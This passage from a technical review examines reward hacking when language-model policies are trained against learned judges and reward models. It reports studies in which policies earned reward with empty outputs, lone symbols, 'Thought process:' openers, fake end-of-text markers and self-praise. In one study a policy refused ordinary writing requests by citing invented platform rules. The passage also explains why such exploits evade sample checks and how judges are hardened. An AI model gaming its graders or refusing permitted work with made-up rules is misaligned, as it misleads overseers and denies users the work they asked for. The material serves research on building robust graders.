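The maths figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they understate how bad the exploited runs eventually became. On science questions, training with the exploited verifier left the policy no better than the starting model.

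Training against General-Verifier produced no visible exploitation here, although all five of Li and colleagues' runs against it had collapsed. The policy here was larger and could write up to 8,192 tokens, so it probably ran out of space less often. The verifier's prompt also contained only the extracted final answer, so the verifier had no half-finished solution to complete. And because the rules reliably rewarded most correct answers, the policy could get high reward by solving problems correctly, whatever the verifier did.

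The policy also did not exploit two other judges. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model the exploited verifier was made from, the policy reached 57.3 on the maths tests after training on DeepscaleR. With xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks, and the policy scored 21.7 on the 2024 AIME at step 550, versus 20.4 for the best version trained with the DeepSeek judge.

The result for the DeepSeek model is puzzling, because lone symbols had fooled it almost as often as they fooled the version with extra training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit it. That explanation isn't very convincing, since writing "{" takes no skill and the same starting model learned to do it against the other verifier. The figures for lone symbols are averages, so the extra training may have made one symbol work far more often than the rest.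 The DeepSeek model's prompt also left out the question in the accuracy tests, and if it did so here too, the model would have been harder to fool.

### What static tests predicted

The next table compares the static and training results. For the first three judges, the static figure is the share of MATH questions on which at least one discovered string worked. For the others, it is the average success of 13 kinds of attack.

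| Judge in training | Static attack success | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 200 or more false positives in 5 of 10 MATH runs |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | Collapse in 5 of 5 runs |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, after rules | 18.8% | Exploited on all three question sets |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after rules | 12.3% | No exploit seen |
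| General-Verifier, after rules | 7.7% | No exploit seen |
| xVerify-3B, after rules | 0.4% | No exploit seen |

In the first three rows, the static test was wrong in both directions. It passed General-Verifier, which led to collapse every time, and it rated Omni-Judge about as badly as Qwen3-30B. In the last four rows, the only judge that a policy exploited was the one with the worst static result. With four judges this could easily be chance, but that test included lone symbols and random characters, which Huang and colleagues had already seen a policy write during training. A static test is probably more useful when its strings come from a real policy's outputs.

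### Training without a correct answer

All these runs used questions with a reference answer. Requests for essays, advice or stories have none, so the judge has to assess quality directly, and researchers have more trouble telling when a policy has stopped doing the task.

Liu and colleagues studied this kind of training at Meta. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

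When the training judge scored immediately, most policies eventually got its maximum score of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't either.

Giving the judge rubrics didn't stop policies from exploiting it either. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric, or list of criteria for a good response, for each instruction. They gave the rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge during its own training and while it trained the policies. The judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b improved, but the policies still earned high rewards from the judge while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell.

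A falling score shows that the policies had learned to get high ratings from the judge at the expense of quality. But it doesn't show that they found a hard exploit, because bloated or flattering answers could produce the same curve as outputs that ignore the instruction completely.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, could in principle also be exploited through the way step scores are combined. If each step earns up to one point and training adds up the points, a correct five-step solution earns at most 5, while twenty true but pointless statements about the problem could earn 20 without reaching an answer. Averaging the points removes the reward for padding, but then stopping after one safe opening step could outscore a full attempt that contains a doubtful step. Either output would fail the task outright. These examples follow only from the scoring arithmetic,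 and a real policy might never learn to write such outputs.

### Refusals that score as good answers

Liu and colleagues read what the Llama policy wrote when trained against judges that reasoned first, and found that it had stopped answering the instructions. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because policies trained against them kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps.

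In their example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model replies that platform policy forbids it to write any text. It then writes a line marking the end of the response, followed by a comment that the response was right to refuse. Next it presents an invented policy that bans 350-word texts and questions about habits, and repeats that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

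This is a hard exploit, even though every sentence is readable, because the user gets none of the requested text and the pattern works for all sorts of instructions. Unlike with a colon, the policy has to read the instruction to invent a rule against it, so the exploit is a template with a gap to fill, like the over-optimised summaries of 2020. It also emerged much more slowly than a one-word exploit. Even on the lowest interpretation of the batch size, the policy had written more than 700,000 responses before its scores rose sharply.

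The refusals fooled both the smaller judge and gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues had already added rules and formatting to gpt-oss-120b's prompt to block manipulation, after seeing exploits in early experiments. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the refusals still fooled the judge.

It also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below only OpenAI's o3 among the models that Liu and colleagues list. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level on the benchmark, perhaps because they behaved differently before this training.

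A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Fell |
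| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b first | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b first | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with rubrics agreed most closely with gpt-oss-120b, yet the policies trained with it did badly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well but led to opposite results. Only the judges in the last two rows had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Judges that had learned to reason for about 43 or 200 tokens produced worse policies on average than those that had learned to reason for about 980.

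A likely explanation is that a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so optimising against that judge would lead the policy to outputs that fool both models. Gao and his co-authors acknowledged this risk in 2022, when they also used one model as the standard for another. If Liu and colleagues had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that reasoning judges prevented exploitation.

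Judges that compare responses in pairs can also be exploited. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that picked the better of two responses, and rewarded each response for the share of its group that it beat. This policy did even better on Arena-Hard-V2, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its outputs contained false end-of-text markers and repeated claims that the response was excellent. They also restated the user's instruction with extra requirements that the policy's own response met but the competing one might not meet.

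These outputs are a less clear case than the refusals, since they respond to the altered instruction and may do part of the task. But the high score was still undeserved, because GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and marked the other response down for missing them.

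## Why do such exploits appear less often in practice?

Published reports describe soft biases, especially a preference for length, far more often than hard exploits. But how often each is reported could differ greatly from how often it occurs in training runs.

### What is known about frequency

Measuring how often these exploits occur would require counting every run that used a learned grader, including abandoned runs, which developers rarely publish. The accidental collapse into "Thought Process:" became public because Zhao and colleagues wrote a paper about it, but another team might have restarted the run without reporting it. Later experiments don't establish a rate either. Li and colleagues saw 8 of 20 runs pass their threshold for collapse, but they had chosen a judge with a known weakness and a very small policy, so their result is weak evidence of how often collapse occurs at a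 large developer.

*SeekJudge* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. A learned grader supplied the reward for agents carrying out tasks on a computer, and a rule-based program separately checked whether they had completed each task. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate usually rose faster according to the grader than according to the program. On average, it rose by 25.0 percentage points more with a grader called CUAJudge, 4.2 more with the paper's own grader and 2.9 more with one called OS-Themis. OS-Themis was stricter than the program both before and after training, but its verdicts still shifted towards acceptance.

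Undeserved reward therefore seems common, and the amount depends heavily on the grader. But the excess includes every attempt that the grader passed and the program rejected, whether the agent did nothing or nearly finished the task. The excess doesn't show how many of these attempts were hard exploits, and some may have been real successes that the program missed.

Large developers may also see less exploitation because they can afford better graders than most published experiments use. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) covers 12 pairings of a judge with a policy and measures a judge's skill by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Policies generally ended up exploiting the more skilled judges less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is wide, though, and a judge that is skilled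 on ordinary answers may still accept empty ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the largest Qwen2.5 judges accepted more contentless responses than the mid-sized ones.

Hard exploits appear less often in published work, and they probably also occur less often in training, though the evidence for that is indirect. Several explanations could be true at once.

### The policy almost never writes the exploit

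Training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never writes. How likely a policy is to write a given string depends on the string's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens is 1 in 100.

Li and colleagues compared the perplexity of two types of string that fool judges. Strings from a gradient search, which uses a model's internal calculations to choose the tokens that push it hardest towards YES, had perplexities between 10⁶ and 10⁸. Strings from their own search, which follows a model's predictions of what comes next, had perplexities between 1 and 100, as did Zhao and colleagues' ten responses.

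Perplexity is an average per token, so the gap widens with each token added. The table gives a worked example for a string of three tokens. It assumes 512 samples per training step, the batch size in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model.

| Perplexity | Chance of writing the string | Average wait for the first sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 steps |
| 100 | 1 in a million | about 1,950 steps |
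| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁵ steps |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²¹ steps |

No run will reach the strings in the last two rows by luck. The chance of reaching a one-in-a-million string depends on how long the run is. The policy has about a 19% chance of writing such a string at least once in 400 steps, and a chance above 99% in 10,400 steps, the length of DeepSeek's longest run in the report.

These figures make the natural strings look somewhat more likely than they are. For each question, Li and colleagues report the lowest perplexity in the group, and a typical string is less probable. They also measured each string as a continuation of the words "Solution Process (Final Step Only):", which may not appear in a policy's training prompts. Most importantly, their figures leave out the end of the response. The exploit requires the policy to write "Okay" and a comma and then stop, which is very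 unlikely even though answers are very likely to begin that way.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens less often, which can make rare responses even rarer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reducing it from 1 to 0.7 for the stage of training that used reward models, because higher values led to incoherent text. At 0.7, a response with a one-in-a-million chance at temperature 1 could become as rare as one in 370 million. The change would also have kept many strange responses from reaching the reward model.

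If graders are protected because policies rarely write the text that fools them, policies should exploit weaknesses close to their normal writing and miss distant ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against Omni-Judge fits this, since it never wrote the chat-software markers that fool that judge. Most improbable text wouldn't score well anyway, as the low scores for random tokens in Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest.

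This argument has a limit, because training changes the probabilities at every step. A low starting probability makes a direct jump to an exploit unlikely, but a series of small changes can still lead the policy to it. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the policy came to repeat "AuthProvider", which the starting model would practically never have written.

### The KL penalty can make it unprofitable

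Even if the policy does write an exploit, the KL penalty may cost more than the exploit earns. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, π(y) the trained policy's probability, r(y) the grader's reward and β the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The quantity r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] must therefore be the same for every response, which gives

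π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, derive the same form and call it an exponential tilting of the starting distribution.

Suppose the starting model writes an exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit earns 1 point more than every other response. The odds of writing the exploit start at about one to a million, and at the optimum they are exp(1/β) times as large.

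| β | Multiplier | Odds of the exploit at the optimum | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 to 1 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.02 to 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485 to 1 | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exploit from a small share of outputs to almost all of them. The exploit appears in about half of outputs when β equals the extra reward divided by ln(1/p), where p is the exploit's starting probability. For this exploit, that threshold is about 0.072. A developer who doesn't know which exploits exist can't calculate the threshold in advance, which may be one reason Pang and colleagues found the penalty hard to tune.

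The formula predicts that exploits should disappear when β is large and take over when it is small. Published runs with small values are consistent with that. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, β was 0.01 and the exploit's average reward was about 0.9, so the multiplier would be around e⁹⁰, or 10³⁹. The penalty could therefore have stopped only exploits that were almost impossible to begin with. Huang and colleagues used no penalty. But runs at many values of β, with everything else held fixed, would test the prediction much better than comparing separate projects.

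DeepSeek's penalty was too weak to explain much either. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a coefficient of 0.001. Its algorithm, GRPO, also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which for rewards of 0 and 1 weakens the penalty relative to the reward by at least a factor of two. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the model from which it measured divergence with the latest policy, so the penalty no longer applied to changes the policy had already learned. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, one replacement would have the same effect as halving β. In the example above, that would raise the exploit's share of responses from 2.2% to 99.8%.

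The example assumes that every response other than the exploit earns the same low reward, which is often false. If a correct answer and an exploit both earn 1, the optimal policy under the penalty produces them in their original proportion. A model that initially solves a question 10% of the time and writes the exploit once in a million attempts would end up with about one exploit for every 100,000 correct answers, however small β is. If its initial chance of solving the question were only one in a billion, exploits would outnumber correct answers 1,000 to 1. This calculation treats each question separately, but a real policy shares its weights across questions, so an exploit learned on hard questions may spread to easy ones.

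The penalty is also least useful against bad outputs that the starting model already favours, as Pang and colleagues found with repetition.

### When a rare, enormous reward escapes the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that with some reward models, a policy can gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, even though its outputs are no better on average. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

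How often such exploits appear depends on how quickly high scores become rare. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, so a score above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that writes such a response once in every 1,000 gains at least a point of average reward, and its divergence from the starting model rises by only about 0.013. If it instead writes responses that score above a million, once in every million, it gains the same average reward for a divergence of about 0.00003. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e⁻ˣ, the same strategy raises the divergence by about 1, however high the scores.

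In this scenario, the exploit might appear in only one in a thousand of the policy's responses, so a developer who read a few dozen would probably see nothing wrong. The theory therefore allows for hard exploits that raise the average reward a lot without causing the kind of visible collapse seen in published runs.

The argument doesn't apply to a judge that outputs only YES or NO, because its reward can't exceed 1. It is also weaker for a reward model used with GRPO, because when a single response in a group of eight scores far above the rest, its advantage is at most √7, or about 2.65, whether it beats the others by 30 points or by 1,000.

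Reward models don't look heavy-tailed on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. The model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were harder to classify. But 16,000 samples are too few to detect a score that occurs once in ten million, and both reward models they tested are now old. The researchers say they can't rule out heavy tails in regions they didn't search.

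They also ran a gradient search for a high-scoring string. The best string scored roughly 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama's probability of writing it was about one in 10⁵⁸², so sampling would almost never produce it. Using it for 1% of responses would raise the average reward by 0.026, and the penalty would apply to a divergence of 13.35. For the same divergence, a policy could always write answers from the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers, which would raise its reward far more.

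The penalty alone would favour ordinary text over this string unless β were below about 0.0019. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 is lower than that, although coefficients for different reward models aren't directly comparable. At 0.001, the formula's optimal policy would write the string almost every time. With a penalty this weak, the main protection is the string's rarity, because a policy would never sample the string and so would never reach that optimum.

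Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the outputs when the grader's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They think real errors aren't independent of quality, because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation, when it should have risen if both conditions held. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

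### Small changes in style may pay first

Policies may also find soft gains so early and easily that they seldom reach a hard exploit. This is conjecture, but there is good reason to expect it.

Training barely reinforces an exploit that the policy rarely produces, even if the exploit adds a lot of reward. If a fraction p of the policy's responses have a feature, such as a bulleted list, and the feature adds Δ to the reward, training reinforces it in proportion to p(1 − p)Δ. This product is 0.025 for a list that appears in half the responses and adds 0.1 points, but 0.000001 for an exploit that appears once in a million responses and adds a full point. Training therefore reinforces the list 25,000 times as strongly, even though the list adds a tenth as much reward. As the policy adopts features like the list, its ordinary responses also score higher, which reduces the exploit's advantage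 over them.

If this explanation is right, longer answers and heavier formatting should appear early in a training run and hard exploits late. Hard exploits should also be more common with yes-or-no judges than with reward models, because such judges give no partial credit to a wrong answer that is slightly better written.

The published runs mostly fit this conjecture, but they would look much the same if it were false. Huang and colleagues' policy improved for hundreds of iterations before it began outputting single symbols, and Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly before their scores for invented refusals rose sharply. But these exploits may have appeared late only because they are rare, and much of the early gain in Huang's run was real progress in mathematics. Most one-word exploits do come from yes-or-no judges, but those judges also differ from reward models in their prompts,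 their training and the tasks they grade.

A direct test would train identical policies against two versions of a reward model, one with a known length bias and one with that bias removed. If soft gains delay hard exploits, the policy trained against the corrected version should reach a hard exploit sooner. None of these runs included that comparison. A positive result would matter to developers because it would mean that removing soft biases has a hidden drawback.

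### Gibberish is easy to see

Anyone who reads a collapsed policy's outputs will notice that something is wrong. A developer can then stop the run, go back to an earlier version, rewrite the judge's prompt or collect new labels. If this explanation is right, hard exploits happen more often than the literature suggests, but few remain in released models.

Soft biases are much harder to notice than hard exploits. Each long or flattering answer looks reasonable by itself, and the bias appears only in statistics over many answers. Released models therefore keep these biases, and outside researchers can study them without access to anyone's training runs. This could make soft biases far more common than hard exploits in published reports, even if hard exploits were common during training.

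Some evidence suggests that developers do react in this way. Liu and colleagues, for instance, kept rewriting their judge's prompt as exploits appeared. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when the policy began to mix languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, although this slightly reduced performance. The company later filtered reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks out of its training data. Language mixing wasn't an exploit of a learned grader, because the reward at that point came from rules, but DeepSeek did change its training to remove a visible fault.

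Reading samples works well only once an exploit is common. If 10% of a policy's responses contain the exploit, a person who reads 20 of them has an 88% chance of seeing at least one example. At 1%, the chance is 18%, and at 0.1% it is 2%. A policy can also collapse quickly. In the run that Li and colleagues traced, the policy went from coherent solutions to empty outputs in about 20 steps, so someone who checked only occasionally could easily see samples from before or after the change and miss how it happened.

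Fluent exploits are harder to catch. A filter for repeated or random text would pass the invented refusals because they consist of ordinary sentences. People would recognise the refusals, but only if they read them. As developers rely more on language models to inspect outputs, gibberish may remain rare while fluent exploits last longer.

This explanation is the hardest to test because the evidence is in the records of abandoned runs. If developers published those records, researchers could learn how often hard exploits occur and how soon people notice them.

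### Developers limit learned graders in long runs

Some developers avoid the problem by not using a learned grader where training would optimize most heavily against it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that for mathematics, coding and logic, DeepSeek used rules that compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". The paper adds that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process, which suggests that developers can't easily patch a grader every time a policy exploits it.

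DeepSeek used learned reward models for far less training than rule-based rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only with rule-based rewards, went through 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. The final model used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, or at most about 205,000 responses if the batch size was unchanged. The company says more steps with these reward models may lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on examples that people had checked and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

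DeepSeek also used a language-model judge in a safer role. To build a set of examples for supervised training, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare some of the sampled answers with the correct ones and kept those that passed. If the judge accepts an empty answer, one bad example enters a large collection, but the policy isn't rewarded for writing more of them in the next batch.

A short period of training on a learned reward can still be worthwhile. During this final stage, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 78.1 to 79.8 on the 2024 AIME. The two benchmarks with large gains are both graded by a language model. DeepSeek had also trained its helpfulness reward model on about 66,000 preferences from DeepSeek-V3, using the Arena-Hard prompt format, so part of the gains may reflect preferences common to DeepSeek-V3 and the benchmarks'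 graders. Whatever their source, gains this large in so few steps give a developer little reason to continue training until the reward model fails.

If this is why hard exploits are rare, they should become more common wherever developers train for a long time against a learned grader. The small experiments, which were designed to do this, are consistent with that prediction. Other runs suggest that limiting the number of steps isn't enough on its own. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed within a pass of about 120,000 responses, and DeepSeek's reward models may have scored more than that. On science questions, Huang and colleagues' own verifier failed after about 200 steps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found no dependable way to predict when exploitation begins. The time of onset had a correlation of 0.51 with the judge's skill and 0.15 with the capability gap between judge and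 policy, but both 95% intervals included zero.

DeepSeek gave reward hacking as its reason for avoiding reward models, but the term covers soft biases as well as hard exploits, so this isn't evidence that its policies wrote gibberish. This is also one company's account from January 2025, and other developers may have made different choices. Developers have strong incentives to use learned graders more widely. Huang and colleagues got better results on science questions when they added General-Verifier to their rules, and *SeekJudge* proposes a learned reward for computer tasks, where writing a separate checking program for each task takes work. DeepSeek describes long training on tasks such as writing, which no rule can mark reliably, as an open problem. If developers solve it by using better judges for longer, they will lose much of the protection that short runs now provide.

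### Why reasoning openers are the exception

Almost none of these barriers apply to a phrase such as "Thought process:", which a policy already writes at the start of real solutions.

Suppose a policy begins one response in 100 with the phrase, and stops right after it in one of every 1,000 such responses. The phrase alone then makes up one response in 100,000, and a run with 512 samples per step will produce it after about 195 steps on average. Rewarding correct solutions can shorten the wait. If solutions that begin with the phrase tend to be correct, updates will make the phrase more common. Once half of all responses begin with it, the phrase alone should appear about every four steps, even if the policy is no more likely to stop after writing it.

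The KL penalty is also a weak obstacle. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in 100,000 and earns one extra point, the optimal policy uses it half the time when β is about 0.087. The string that Kwa and colleagues found needed a β below 0.0019, although it earned more than twice as much extra reward. On questions that a weak policy can't answer, a yes-or-no judge also offers few small gains, so a phrase that passes competes with few other ways to earn reward.

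Developers are also less likely to limit the grader in this setting because reference-based judging looks safe, and a team might well use a judge for a whole run. The phrase is easy to see once it dominates the responses, but by then the run has already failed. An empty response is even easier for the policy to produce, since it only has to end its answer before writing anything.

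## Can a grader be made resistant?

Extra training can make a judge reject nearly all the contentless responses used in the first tests. In the few experiments that trained a policy against a hardened judge, false positives fell by more than 90% on average. Protection against new exploits is less certain and depends on how varied the training examples are. In some cases, the extra training made a judge much easier to fool with strings it hadn't seen.

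### Training a judge on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training the judge on empty responses labelled NO. They sampled 20,000 questions from the 160,000 marked responses used to train Multi-sub RM. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only its first sentence. One of these sentences is only a statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations. They labelled the sentences NO, added them to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, which they call Master-RMs.

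The added sentences included none of the ten master keys. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted the keys only 0.1% of the time on average, and its highest rate was 2.9%, for a colon on NaturalReasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%. The smaller model still marked real answers well, agreeing with human verdicts on 500 responses with a kappa of 0.90 and scoring 94.5% on VerifyBench.

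Li and colleagues later tested the smaller Master-RM with strings that their search had found on other models. The table compares it with Multi-sub RM, which was trained the same way but without the first sentences, and with the model both started from. The last column gives the percentage of MATH questions on which at least one new string fooled the judge.

| Judge | Ten keys, average | Ten keys, worst case | New strings on MATH |
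|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 99.9 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 9.6 |

The first sentences removed most of the remaining weakness to the ten keys but made almost no difference to the new strings. On the other three question sets, the two trained judges were also within half a percentage point of each other. Most of Master-RM's wider resistance therefore seems to come from the 160,000 ordinary examples. (The new strings for Qwen2.5-7B came from a search on that model itself, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.)

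The 9.6% also overstates the danger from any one string, because the test used hundreds of them. In a test with 50 questions from each set, Li and colleagues added the strings to wrong solutions rather than submitting them in place of solutions, and neither trained judge accepted any of the results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases typical of the end of a solution, such as those announcing a check of the work, might also fool judges, but they leave this to future research.

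### Why the mix of strings matters

For each judge, Li and colleagues built 10,000 training examples, some containing strings from their own search. Half were correct answers in untidy formatting, labelled YES. The other half, labelled NO, were bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings embedded in plausible solutions. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the rest of the judge unchanged.

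To test whether the training generalised, they trained the judge on strings found on models from its own family and tested it on strings found on other families. For Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama, this gave 265 training strings and 572 test strings. The table shows how often at least one string fooled Omni-Judge, averaged over four question sets.

| Strings used in training | Training strings succeed (%) | Unseen strings succeed (%) |
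|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 30.4 |
| All 265, in their natural proportions | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| All 265, with equal weight for nine classes | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| The 10 that fooled the judge on most questions | 1.3 | 98.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues' ten keys | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 spread over the nine classes | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 20 spread over the nine classes | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| 50 spread over the nine classes | 0.7 | 99.9 |

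The nine classes group the strings by visible features. One contains short ordinary text, another markers that open the assistant's turn in a chat, and a third imitations of the "Reference Answer" heading in the judge's prompt. Two classes account for 230 of the 265 strings, while the five rarest have no more than two strings each. A class with two strings makes up less than 1% of the string examples in natural proportions, but 11% when all classes are weighted equally.

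The unbalanced training seems to have lacked this. On Multi-subject RLVR, 99% of the successful attacks on the unbalanced version imitated the "Reference Answer" heading, which Li and colleagues had found on Qwen models.

Every version in the table rejected its own training strings almost perfectly, but two were far easier to fool with unseen strings than the original judge was. A developer who tested only the training strings would have thought both were big improvements.

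Li and colleagues attribute the failure with 50 strings to the rare classes running out, which means 41 of the 50 come from just two classes. But the full set of 265 is even more lopsided, and training on it in natural proportions gave 32.3%, far below 99.9%. Each balanced subset also had only one training run, so the 99.9% could partly be bad luck, and the 4.0% from ten strings could be good luck.

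Balance made little difference for the Qwen judges. On Qwen3-30B, unseen strings succeeded on 98.3% of questions before training, 0.4% after unbalanced training and 0.6% after balanced training. Li and colleagues attribute the small difference to a more even mix of strings in the Qwen training sets.

The hardened judges still accepted nearly all correct answers, but the test was easy because the answers had the same untidy formatting as the judges' training examples. Training runs are a better check, since a policy writes its solutions in its own way.

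### Training against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues repeated their runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, this time using a hardened Qwen3-30B as the judge. They used the version with unbalanced training and again did ten runs on each dataset.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
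| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs with 200 or more | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Approved outputs that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All outputs that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

No run against the hardened judge reached the threshold for collapse. On GSM8K, three runs against the original judge did, but this difference could still be chance. If hardening had no effect, all three collapses would fall among the original judge's runs about one time in ten. The false positive counts are stronger evidence, because nearly every run with the hardened judge had fewer false positives than the typical run with the original.

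The hardened judge also resisted empty outputs, an exploit the search hadn't targeted, since it produced only strings of one to seven tokens. Across the 20 runs, the number of empty outputs approved fell from 11,594 to 74. In the MATH run that Li and colleagues examined, the remaining false positives were mostly coherent solutions with wrong answers, which are ordinary grading errors.

Even with the hardened judge, two of the ten MATH runs ended in very short outputs, down from five of ten before, and in one GSM8K run the outputs averaged zero words over the last 30 steps. The judge approved only 68 wrong outputs in that entire run, so it must have rejected most of the 480 that the policy wrote in those steps. Hardening removed the reward for empty outputs, but a policy that already writes only empty outputs still gets no update.

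These runs covered only maths and used 8,000 outputs each, whereas Huang and colleagues' policy produced several million before it exploited their verifier. Li and colleagues also trained a larger policy, but only against the original judge. They tried to compare the two hardened versions of Omni-Judge in training, but the policy never found the exploits that fool the original version. The evidence that a balanced mix is better therefore comes only from static tests.

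### Retraining reward models on an attacker's replies

The same approach works for reward models, but labels are harder to obtain because there is no correct answer to check against. Bukharin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the attacker described earlier, which searches for replies that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. They paired each reply it found with an ordinary reply to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better, without asking people. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

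They did this with new 8-billion-parameter reward models and didn't retrain the three leading models they had attacked. Policies trained against the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the test with a gold reward model, peak quality was only slightly higher, and most of the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards. The hardened model's score on RewardBench hardly changed (84.0, compared with 83.3), which is another case where a standard test doesn't reflect most of a difference in robustness.

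Robust reward model training (RRM) is a simpler method that adds comparisons in which the worse reply is a random answer to some other prompt. This teaches a reward model that a reply has to address the prompt, which should help against any exploit that ignores the question. Bukharin and colleagues found that RRM was a strong baseline, but that training with their attacker's replies was more stable. Developers could combine the two methods.

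Using more than about 1,000 of the attacker's replies made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the replies are too similar, so a reward model overfits to them. Adding more strings of the same few kinds also did harm with Omni-Judge. The method also needs more compute, with two rounds taking 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training on human feedback.

The labels also depend on the second reward model being right. If it wrongly gives a good reply a very low score, the retrained model learns to reject good replies. Retraining does not fix flaws that the two models share.

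### Ensembles and shared errors

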